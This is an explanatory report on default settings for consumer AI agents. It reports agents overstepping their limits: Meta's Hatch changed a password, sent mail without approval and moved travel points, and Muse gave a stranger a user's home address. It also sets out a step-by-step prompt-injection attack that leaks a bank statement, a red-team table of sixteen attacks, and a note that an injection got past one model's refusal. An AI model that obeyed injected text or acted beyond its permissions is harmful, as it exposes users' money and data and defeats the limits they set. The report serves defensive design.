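# Safe default settings for consumer AI agents

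## What is a safe default, and why does it matter so much for non-experts?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or gets stuck. Consumer agents do everyday jobs for private individuals, such as answering mail, booking a table or reordering groceries. Like any software, they come with default settings, which are the values in place before the user changes anything. In a company, an administrator can review those values before anyone starts work, but a household has no administrator, so the maker's choices stay in force until somebody in the house changes them.

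A woman might set up such an agent to manage her family's week. She connects her email, her calendar and a shop that already has her card details. This takes a few minutes, which she spends mostly pressing "continue". Before she gives the agent its first task, its maker has already decided whether it can see her whole mailbox or just one folder, whether it can send and delete emails or only read and draft them, whether it needs her approval to buy something, which websites it can open, and whether it keeps working while she sleeps.

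Each of those choices concerns a *permission*, a rule about what the agent may see or do. The agent acts through *tools*, which are functions the model can call, such as "search the mailbox" or "place an order". A *connector* links the agent to an outside account and provides a set of tools; the woman set up three connectors. A *skill* is an add-on, often from a third party, that gives the agent instructions or code for a new kind of task, such as comparing train fares. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, so that a mistake can do less damage.

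### Open, partial and closed defaults

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) use "default stance" to mean what a system does before any user has configured it. They surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and classified each system's stance as open, partial or closed.

Under an *open* default, the agent may do nearly everything unless the user restricts it. When the woman asks for help with a school trip, the agent reads the messages about it, replies to the teacher, pays the fee with the saved card and deletes the reminder, all without asking her. Under a *partial* default, the agent takes common actions on its own but asks before risky ones. It reads the messages and drafts the reply, then asks before it sends or pays. Under a *closed* default, the agent may do nothing until she allows it. It tells her that it has no access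 to the mailbox, and she has to find the right switch before it can look for the teacher's message.

The real products in the survey are mostly tools for programmers. Aider, a coding assistant, comes with no sandbox, so it counts as open. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before dangerous actions in its standard mode, so it counts as partial. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off, and Wang and colleagues class it as closed. Some systems mix the stances. OpenClaw denies actions at the agent level but lets tools inside its sandbox run. A consumer product could do the same, for example with an open setting for reading the calendar and a closed one for making card payments.

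Wang and colleagues write that open defaults are the source of every public incident in their collection, but they give little support for such a strong claim. The only incident they name there is the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Elsewhere they trace that incident to an over-broad sandbox configuration, which may or may not have been the default. They rate closed defaults as the safest and also the most work to configure.

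### Fail-safe defaults

The argument for denying access by default is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, the system denies access unless specified conditions are met.

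Part of their reasoning is that designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things in it, and it is safer if access to those is blocked. They also noticed that an error in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, while an error in a rule that excludes tends to allow access, which can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the maker of the woman's agent lets it write only to people in her address book. If her dentist's new address is missing from the book, the message fails and she finds out the same day. If the agent may instead write to anybody not on a blocklist, and a fraudster's new address is missing from the list, the message goes out and nothing on her screen looks unusual. Agents make the problem worse because they run into web pages, files and shops that no designer listed.

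Two more of the eight principles apply to consumer settings. Least privilege means that a program should run with only the permissions it needs, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Psychological acceptability means that the protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. The two can conflict. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be checked again carefully.

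Their own examples were an airline's reservation desk and a warehouse's stock reports, where managers decide who may see what. A closed default needs someone like that to grant access. In *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents*, Ou (2026) describes applying the closed default, a habit from his work on business software, to consumer products. People had to configure things they did not understand before they could start, and fewer of them completed setup. This is one designer's recollection and he gives no figures, but it fits the survey's finding about the work that closed defaults require.

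A default is safe for a non-expert if she can leave every setting alone and the agent will do the ordinary jobs she got it for, while neither an attacker nor a mistake by the agent can do her serious harm. Her protection then does not depend on her knowing what a connector is. "Safe" cannot simply mean "closed", because a fully closed agent would protect her from serious harm but may well fail to do those jobs.

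### Do people keep the defaults they get?

The more often people leave default settings unchanged, the more those settings matter. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. It begins with organ donation, where enrolment is in the high nineties per cent in opt-out countries, which enrol people unless they object, and only in the tens in opt-in countries, where people have to sign up. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison proves little by itself. The meta-analysis itself uses direct comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice.

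They found 58 such datasets in 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where the choice was a plain yes or no, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points, which is large for a change as small as pre-ticking a box. These results do not show that nearly everyone keeps the default, and the studies did not measure how many people never open a settings page.

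The results also varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. I², the estimated share of variation between results that is not due to sampling noise, was 98%. Defaults had larger effects on purchasing decisions and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices.

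Defaults are one kind of nudge, a small design change meant to steer people's choices, and a later dispute about nudges affects how far the figure of 0.68 can be trusted. A 2022 meta-analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Two groups replied in letters to the journal that publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave others unpublished, had inflated the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got a corrected average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got values from −0.01 to 0.08.

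Neither group concluded that defaults have no effect. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect of nudges that only give information. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, they called the evidence undecided, with an estimated effect of 0.12 and a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues were pessimistic about nudges overall but named defaults as an exception. However, they cite the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for that exception, so it adds no independent support.

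A more telling comparison uses trim and fill, a method that estimates which results are missing from the published record and adds them back. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to nudges in general, the average effect fell to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, it added eight studies and the average rose to 0.80. They urged caution about their bias checks, which can mislead when results vary this much. Neither letter applies the newer corrections to the 58 default datasets alone, which would be the obvious next step.

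The methods blog Data Colada argued that averaging such different nudge studies produces a meaningless result, with or without correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the example of an included study that served larger cafeteria portions and found that people ate more. The same post estimates, using its own statistical tool, that about 72% of the significant positive findings would hold up in an exact repeat. By contrast, Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) describes a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction and no robust way to predict which nudges work. This summary is second-hand, but if it is right, it weakens the case for treating defaults as special.

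None of this work concerns AI agents, and Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2017. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a review and meta-analysis, is closer to the subject, but it found relatively few studies of defaults. It is reasonable to expect a pre-selected setting to sway many users of an agent, though nobody can yet say how many.

### When defaults do not stick

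Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why people stick with defaults. People may read the default as a recommendation, they may see it as already theirs and leaving it as a loss, or they may not want to make the effort to change it. Coders rated each study's design on all three. Designs that suggested the default was recommended or already in place had larger effects. The effort needed to change the default made no measurable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. It does vary in real life. Chile, for example, replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

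These explanations also suggest when defaults have less influence. An experiment that the meta-analysis cites found weaker effects among people who distrusted whoever had set the default. Strong preferences may also weaken the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that environmental defaults had smaller effects because people may hold firmer views about the environment.

If the guess is right, a restrictive agent is close to the worst case. In the retirement plan that Ou cites, participation rose from 37% to 85% once employees had to opt out instead of opting in. A new employee who does nothing ends up saving, and the default hasn't blocked anything she tried to do that day. The woman with the agent connected her mail because she wanted the agent to deal with it. Each time a restrictive setting stops the agent, she sees an unfinished task and probably the switch that would let it proceed.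 Saltzer and Schroeder thought the great merit of a refusal was that people notice it quickly, but here noticing it gives her a reason to turn the setting off.

An open setting never annoys her this way. If the agent can delete mail without asking, she has no reason to think about deletion until it deletes the wrong message. Users therefore seem likely to keep dangerous defaults longer than protective ones, although no study in this literature has tested this on agents. Wang and colleagues do observe that users of closed systems, again mainly programmers, relax the configuration and later forget they did so more often than other users. A maker who wants users to keep restrictions on would therefore do best to apply them to actions that are hard to undo and that ordinary tasks seldom need. Permanently emptying a mailbox is a good candidate, but within a week she will switch off any restriction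 on reading tomorrow's appointments.

### Safe defaults, safe models and warnings

A safe default is also different from a safe model. Suppose someone hides a line in an email telling the agent to forward the month's bank statements to a stranger. This is prompt injection, text placed in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Training can make the model less likely to obey. If it does obey, a default setting that stops the agent from writing to unknown addresses limits the harm, provided that software outside the model enforces the setting.

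In many products, a rule that a user types in plain language, such as "Never send anything without checking with me," is only more text for the model to read, though it is easy to mistake for a setting. A well-made injection may override it. Wang and colleagues found that, in the tools they surveyed, end users' natural-language rules mostly depend on the model's compliance, whereas developers and administrators can write rules that separate software enforces every time. They conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default. Non-experts therefore depend on the maker both to choose the restrictions and to enforce them where the model cannot override them.

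Warnings fail for a different reason. A notice that the agent can make mistakes doesn't limit what the agent can do, and it helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A default works even if nobody reads about it. Browser makers faced this problem when most people ignored warnings about insecure websites. Wang and colleagues recount that researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe behaviour automatic, and that users did better. Runtime approval, a prompt that asks the user to allow or deny one action just before it happens, falls between the two. The default setting can guarantee that the agent holds an order until the woman has answered, but it cannot make her read what she is about to buy.

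## What can go wrong if the user changes nothing?

The woman with the family agent has connected it to her mail, her calendar and a shop, and has left every setting at its default. An outsider may manipulate the agent, or the agent may on its own do something she never asked for.

An agent's *attack surface* is everything an outsider could use to influence the agent or reach its data. For a household agent, it includes the text the agent reads, the people who can send it messages, the skills it has installed, the notes it keeps between tasks, and the passwords and keys it holds. If strangers can reach the agent over the internet, that connection is part of the attack surface too.

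### Text the agent reads

The text an agent reads is the hardest part to close off, because most of the agent's work is reading. According to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, prompt injection can make an agent ignore a limit its owner set, such as "Don't spend more than $25." A criminal can do this without breaking into an account or installing anything.

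This works because the model receives the woman's words and the email's words in one text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents of this kind run. The software builds a list of messages containing the agent's standing instructions, its notes about the user, descriptions of its tools and then the user's request. The model reads the list and produces the next step. If that step is a tool call, such as opening an email, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and gives the whole list back to the model, which works out its next step from all of it.

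Software usually labels the parts of the list so that the model can tell a user's message from a tool's result, but the model reads the labels as it reads everything else. Training can teach it to give the user's words more weight. This usually works, but it may still fail when the wording is unfamiliar. The labels can also be wrong. GitLab's database of software flaws lists one in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install themselves. OpenClaw stored messages from another of the agent's sessions as though the user had typed them, so the model could mistake them for the user's instructions.

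Ordinary computers had a similar problem. They keep programs and data in the same memory, so attackers could plant code where a program expected data and get the computer to run it. Operating systems now mark some areas of memory as data only, and the computer refuses to run anything stored there. Pirch and colleagues say the problem is harder for agents because everyday language mixes data and instructions, and current models cannot reliably separate them. They consider existing defences against prompt injection useful, but not a boundary anyone should rely on.

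The user often wants the agent to follow instructions in her mail. If she tells it to deal with the messages from school, and a teacher asks for a signed form by Friday, the agent should send the form. The agent couldn't do this if a filter removed every instruction from incoming mail. It has to judge which requests she would agree to, which depends on who sent them and what they ask for, but a fraudster can imitate a teacher's wording.

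### From one email to the harm

Suppose the agent's default settings let it read the whole mailbox, open web pages and send mail without asking for approval.

1. A stranger sends the woman an advertisement for children's shoes. The email also contains a sentence that does not show on her screen. It tells any assistant that reads it to send the latest bank statement to an outside address.
2. She never opens the email. Two days later she asks the agent to summarise the week's mail.
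3. The agent searches the mailbox, and the software adds the text of forty messages to the list, including the hidden sentence.
4. The model mistakes the sentence for part of its task and searches the mailbox again, this time for a bank statement. The mail service receives a permitted search from an agent with a valid login.
5. The statement joins the list, and the model calls the sending tool with the stranger's address. The software checks whether the agent may send mail. She connected the mailbox with sending switched on, so the message goes out.
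6. The agent returns to the summary. It tells her about the school trip, the dentist and a sale on shoes.

The user may never find out what the agent did. According to Pirch and colleagues, how much she sees of its intermediate steps depends on the chat app and on how much detail the agent is set to show. A copy of the message may be in her sent folder, if she thinks to look there.

The stranger needed no password or malware, because the agent had every permission the attack used before she gave it its first task. If the agent had been able to read only the folder for school messages, it would have found no bank statement. A rule enforced outside the model against writing to unknown addresses would have stopped the email. However, blocking email alone still lets data out, since opening a web page sends information to whoever runs the page. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds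 one channel restricted can use another.

Something close to this has happened in a demonstration. BeyondMachines' *Clawdbot security issues* reports that researchers used prompt injection to make OpenClaw (then named Clawdbot) forward email without permission in under five minutes. This shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but not how often it would succeed against a particular model.

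### People who can message the agent

The shoe advertisement got in through the woman's ordinary inbox. Some agents also take orders through chat, so it matters whose messages they accept. OpenClaw's users talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw's *Security* page says that on most channels, the agent sends unknown senders a pairing code instead of processing their messages. In group chats, it accepts messages only from listed groups, and usually only when somebody mentions it by name. On a few workplace channels, it accepts messages from every member of the workspace.

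These defaults are sensible, but software can apply them badly. GitLab's database lists a flaw in which OpenClaw could check Telegram senders by username instead of by a permanent number. A username can pass to somebody else, so a stranger could get in while the owner's list of trusted people still looked correct.

A case at Meta shows what can happen when an agent that can change people's accounts talks to anybody. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI chatbot to help people who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers persuaded the chatbot to reset the login details of other people's Instagram accounts, and it didn't check who was asking (Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). They took over accounts belonging to the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, among others. The first reports described a weekend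 attack, but *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes months of abuse and thousands of victims, based on Meta's breach notice. The trick worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone.

This was a company's support bot, and the victims had not set it up or chosen its settings. A personal agent that answers its owner's messages could have the same weakness if it can change accounts and relies on the model to determine who is asking.

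### Skills, memory and saved passwords

A skill comes from outside, like an email, but the agent treats it as guidance for its work. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model chooses the actual steps when the task runs. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different days, which makes it hard to check by reading it in advance.

Marketplaces now offer more than a million skills, and some are malicious. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. The security firm Koi reported 341, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet. The two counts may overlap.

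A user who changes nothing can still be exposed to this even though she installs no skills, because agents like OpenClaw can add skills themselves or even rewrite their own code. Whether the agent may do so without asking is therefore also a default setting. OpenClaw has a security check for dangerous code, but Pirch and colleagues found that it recognised only one way of writing a certain risky command.

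An attack can remain in an agent's memory after the user deletes the message that carried it. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep notes about the user and her tasks in text files. When the list of messages grows too long, the agent condenses it, and a line planted by an attacker can end up in the notes. For example, an email could lead the agent to record a false new account number for the family's plumber. If the user deletes the email in March and asks the agent to pay the plumber in June, the agent could still use the false number, even though nothing suspicious is left in her inbox.

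Saved passwords and keys make every other problem more serious. An agent needs them to get into the user's accounts, and whoever controls the agent can use them too. BeyondMachines reports that exposed Clawdbot installations stored keys for AI services as plain text. Because password-reset links and login codes arrive by email, letting an agent read the user's mail may also give it a way into her other accounts, even though the permission screen doesn't mention them.

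### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also do damage by itself. *Overreach* is any action or data access beyond the task the user gave, whether or not an attacker is involved. The most detailed consumer examples come from Hatch, the codename of a personal agent Meta tested with its own employees in 2026.

In August an employee reported that Hatch, an AI agent Meta was testing internally, had accessed Gmail and then, without consent, changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays this and other cases from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Hatch sent an email without permission. It moved a tester's Chase Travel points into a hospitality account instead of booking a hotel, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026).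 It also directed an employee to place an order on a scam website.

The email is the most telling of these cases. Shopifreaks adds that the tester had typed an instruction to clear the message first, as a careful user would, but Hatch did not follow it. The scam site is harder to classify. A fraudster built it, but neither account mentions a hidden instruction, so Hatch may simply have failed to recognise a fraudulent shop, as people do.

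In one further case, an outsider attacked Hatch through the inbox, as in the attack with the shoe advertisement. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password by emailing the account it could read. Only the other cases show what the agent did when nobody was trying to trick it.

These cases all come from one article, The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts*, and from tests meant to find such problems before release. The retellings do not include the number of tasks tested, so no failure rate can be calculated from them. In response, Meta reportedly added a "hard gate" that makes Hatch stop for approval before sensitive actions, and a vault for reset links and login codes. It evidently did not expect better training alone to solve the problem.

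Kumari also mentions a study that does give a rate. Researchers found unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges held by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Hacking tasks encourage rule-breaking more than booking a restaurant does, so the figure is weak evidence about household use.

An agent can also overreach by reading too much. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur, told CBS News that he lets several agents go through his Gmail to sort receipts, and that in ten minutes they found subscriptions he no longer used. The task required only the receipts, but the agents have permission to read the whole mailbox, and he accepts that they also see sensitive family matters. Franco had thought about this trade-off, but a user who just presses "continue" grants the same access without considering it.

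### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues then tested how well current agents withstand attacks. They grouped open-source assistants into four types and chose the most popular project of each type on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw represented the feature-rich assistants. IronClaw is a rewrite of the same idea with security as its main aim. Nanobot is designed to have as little code as possible. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

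All four are programs that people install on their own machines, unlike apps that a company runs for its customers. The researchers chose them because these programs expose the broadest attack surface with the least central control. The results therefore do not apply directly to hosted consumer agents.

The researchers in this study used the recommended default settings wherever possible, reasoning that a typical user would run those. An important exception was Nanobot's sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default. The researchers switched it on, as the project's documentation recommends, so a person who installed Nanobot and changed nothing would have less protection than the tested version had.

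Every agent ran on qwen3.5-122b-a10b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The researchers reset each agent to a clean state before every test. They monitored the operating system to see which files and connections the agent used, so they did not depend on its own account. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal at least once in three trials, so the results show what an attacker can achieve in three tries, not how often a single attempt works.

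In 11 of the 16 attack scenarios, the attacker was a person who could message the agent, and in the other 5 the attack came through a skill. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Class of attack | Scenarios | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot (sandbox switched on) | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the agent to run unapproved commands or code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
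| Reaching protected files, settings and passwords | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unauthorised messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs and security checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed every test. IronClaw failed seven, but four others could not be run on it, partly because it has fewer features. One test also did not apply to Nanobot.

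Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user got the agent to reveal a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the agent sent an unrequested message to an outside account. The first attack would matter only if people share an agent. In a family, for example, a teenager could read what his mother told it about his birthday present or her health.

OpenClaw's documentation treats each installation as a single zone of trust and lists separating users' conversations among the extra protections an owner can set up. It also states that an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations by default. OpenClaw's makers could fairly say that this isn't a bug and that they never promised to keep users apart, but the documentation does little to help a family that has never read it.

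The same documentation calls the defaults conservative and tells the owner, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape." Those defaults mostly limit who can reach the agent. The 16 failures out of 16 concern a different risk, because Pirch and colleagues assumed that pairing worked. Their attackers were people the agent already listened to, or skills already on the machine, and OpenClaw's defaults offered very little protection against them.

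NemoClaw is OpenClaw in a protective wrapper, so comparing the two is the closest thing to a test with and without a sandbox. Successful attacks on protected files, settings and passwords fell from five with OpenClaw to one with NemoClaw. The total number of successful attacks fell only from 16 to 11, because the wrapper did not stop users or skills inside it from interfering with one another. A sandbox protects the computer around the agent, but much of what a household cares about, such as its mail and secrets, is inside the sandbox with the agent.

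Pirch and colleagues repeated the OpenClaw and IronClaw tests with three other models. IronClaw's results hardly changed. Seven attacks succeeded with each Gemini model, one of them after rewording, and six with GPT-5.5. OpenClaw's results changed much more, with eleven successful attacks on Gemini-2.5-pro, nine on Gemini-2.5-flash and five on GPT-5.5. The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial share of the attacks. That is true of the five that still worked with GPT-5.5, the most capable model. But OpenClaw's drop from 16 successful attacks with the original model to five is large, so the headline result clearly depends partly on the model used.

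Five is probably too low, though, because the researchers saved money by not adapting the wording of the OpenClaw attacks to the new models, as a real attacker would. When Gemini-2.5-pro refused one attack on IronClaw, a simple injection got round the refusal. In the same test, GPT-5.5 carried out the underlying action and withheld only the full text of the secret. A better model lowers the risk, but a maker cannot guarantee that it will refuse an attack.

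From this they argue for security by default, meaning that a system should be reasonably safe without special configuration. A cautious user could choose stricter settings, but she would need to know in detail what each one does, and nobody can reasonably expect that of the average person. The experiment shows that the defaults of these four agents leave serious gaps, but it did not test a stricter configuration of each agent to see which gaps would close and which ordinary tasks would stop working.

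### OpenClaw on the open internet

In early 2026 OpenClaw was also the best-known case of agents that strangers could find online. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a hobby project, and its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw within a few days in January. He warned that "Most non-techies should not install this," but many people installed it in a hurry, and tens of thousands of copies soon answered requests from anywhere in the world.

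Strangers could reach the *gateway*, the part of OpenClaw that receives messages and shows the owner's control page. Anyone who gets into the gateway can command the agent and use everything connected to it, including a mailbox.

The counts differ widely:

- Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) found thousands of installations between 26 and 28 January.
- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.
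- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.
- The security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenClaw Security* (2026) credits the same firm with a count of over 135,000.
- CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March, after a sharp fall from the February peak.

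Much of the difference comes from how and when people counted. Censys searched on a single day for control pages with either of the two older names in the title, so it may have missed copies that already had the new name. Cruz, of the security firm Bitsight, counted distinct installations over 13 days, including some that had since disappeared. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations sharing 28,663 internet addresses, and its count kept rising during the investigation. None of these counts shows how many people lost anything.

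Censys found that most of the exposed installations it saw still required a token, a kind of password. But Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password, and that versions from before the final change of name could run with no login at all. People were still installing one of these, Moltbot, after OpenClaw had replaced it. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of the installations it observed had known flaws that could let an attacker run code on the machine. According to Techzine, a version released on 29 January fixed the critical flaws, but most installations were running older versions, so owners who changed nothing left the flaws in place.

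Attackers have searched for OpenClaw and other AI software. SANS Internet Storm Center runs decoy computers that record what visitors try, and one logged 52 requests for such software between 10 March and 13 April. Cruz quotes operators of another decoy who saw the first probes within minutes. Some of those visitors bypassed the model and attacked the gateway directly, so training the model against prompt injection would not have helped.

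### Was the default to blame?

Sources disagree about why so many gateways were exposed. A gateway can accept connections only from its own computer, or from every network the computer is connected to. Techzine (citing SecurityScorecard) and Bitdefender both say that OpenClaw accepts them from every network by default. If they are right, the maker's default setting exposed people who changed nothing. Yet Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) both attribute SecurityScorecard's findings to misconfiguration, which suggests that the owners made a mistake.

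The evidence from the time points to a local-only default on ordinary computers. Censys wrote, based on its January scan, that OpenClaw listens locally by default. The same default appears in an advisory in GitLab's database covering versions up to 2026.2.9, from the weeks when the scans took place. Cruz describes a setup in which the owner chooses between local access, wider network access and a private network. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that early versions were open and those from 2026.4 onwards are local, but this conflicts with both Censys and the advisory. The claim that OpenClaw was open by default is therefore wrong as a general statement.

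The claim that the gateway is open by default may be right about containers. A container is a packaged copy of a program that runs in its own isolated space, often on a rented server. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway listens on all networks when the software detects a container and the owner hasn't chosen a setting. OpenClaw's *Networking and storage* guide explains that the owner's browser, which is outside the container, could not otherwise reach the control page. The documentation adds that a gateway open to other computers will not start without a login. A security firm that examined a container could honestly have reported an open default, though nobody has shown that this is how the disagreement arose. The documentation describes the current software, and containers may have behaved differently in January.

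Cruz thinks most exposure began with convenience. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server, often on the advice of online influencers, and opened the gateway to the network. OpenClaw then blocked the connection and showed an error message that named the setting to change. Many people changed it. Others put a second program in front of the gateway, which made every visitor look like a local one. These owners had overridden a safe default to get the remote access they had installed the agent for.

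A less obvious risk comes from ready-made scripts. E2B, a company that hosts software for developers, offers one on its *OpenClaw gateway* page that opens the gateway to the network and turns off the check on which device is connecting. Someone who runs it unchanged gets an agent with weaker protection than OpenClaw's own default, because the script's writer chose the settings and OpenClaw's makers had no say in them.

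Nobody has published how many of the exposed gateways came from each route. Researchers cannot easily distinguish the routes in scans, because a gateway that its owner opened on purpose looks much the same from outside as one that a container or script opened. To count them, researchers would need to survey the owners or use a scan that could recognise the type of installation.

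## What should the settings cover on the first day?

Some OpenClaw owners exposed their agents by changing a setting. The woman with the family agent won't change any settings, so its maker has to choose them all for her, including ones she will never know exist. Security agencies and industry groups have published plenty of advice on these choices since 2025, but nearly all of it is for organisations.

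### Advice written for organisations

The most authoritative text is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A family's inbox contains bank statements and doctors' letters, so a company that followed this advice literally could not offer a mail agent.

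OWASP, a community project that publishes security guidance, is more permissive. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a personal assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail. The developer picked a mail extension that can also send mail, so the assistant is open to the same attack as in the shoe advertisement. One of OWASP's remedies is an extension that can only read mail. This is a better starting point for a consumer product than the agencies' rule, because the mailbox stays connected and the assistant can still do its job.

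OWASP then published a list of the ten main risks of agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list with incidents mostly from workplace and programming tools. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This adds to least privilege, because an agent that needs permission to send mail may not need to send it without asking.

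Little of this guidance mentions consumers. OWASP addressed its first report on agent threats to "builders and defenders", meaning developers and security staff. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre is unusual in listing individuals with connected personal accounts among those at risk. Most other advice for consumers comes from experts in press interviews, who tell users what to refuse but rarely discuss which settings makers should ship.

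The agencies advise organisations to start an agent with little access and widen it in phases, which also suits a household well. A company's staff would evaluate the agent before each phase. A household can start with narrow settings on the first day and would naturally widen them when a task needs more access.

### Three tests for an action

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether anyone can reverse them. For a household, a maker can turn this into three tests:

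- Can the user undo the action?
- Does it affect other people or money?
- Does it expose sensitive data?

An agent can take an action without asking if the user can undo it, it affects only her, and it exposes nothing. Otherwise, the agent should normally wait for her approval. These defaults don't depend on how likely an action is, because an attacker chooses which action to attempt and may well choose a rare one.

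A maker should treat "add an entry" and "invite someone" as different permissions, even if the calendar service offers them as one. If the agent puts a dentist appointment on the wrong day in a private calendar, the user can move it, and nobody else has seen the mistake. If the agent adds a guest to an entry, the calendar sends an invitation. The user can still delete the entry, but the guest has already read the invitation and may have booked a babysitter.

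A real example of the marketplace reply comes from September 2026, when Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and answered "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night. Robb knew nothing about it. He had chosen "always allow" when he connected his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, but he expected the agent to check with him first.

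That reply fails all three tests. Robb could not make the buyer forget the address, the visit affected the buyer and could have affected anyone at home, and an address is sensitive. A reply saying the keyboard is still available also reaches another person, but it reveals nothing private and a second message can correct it. So applying the tests takes some judgement about how serious an effect is, and a single switch for "reply to buyers" is too coarse. A safer default would let the agent answer questions about the item, but make it wait before it accepts a price, agrees to a meeting or gives out contact details.

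Whether a purchase can be undone depends largely on what the agent buys. The woman can return shoes if she takes the time and pays the postage, but perhaps not a cheap train ticket. Either way, money leaves her account and the shop learns her name and address. She can't count on her card issuer to refund her. Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that the issuer would argue she had authorised the agent to use the card. That is one lawyer's reading of American law, but it is a good reason not to rely on refunds to undo an agent's purchases.

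Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert, said she would let an agent compare deals but not buy. As a default, the agent would fill the basket and stop, so that the shopper sees the seller, the total and the delivery address before paying. The total is worth checking even when nothing has gone wrong. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, said that shoppers using Walmart's own agent had baskets almost 40% larger than those who browsed normally. This doesn't prove that the agent made them spend more, because people planning a big shop may be more inclined to use it.

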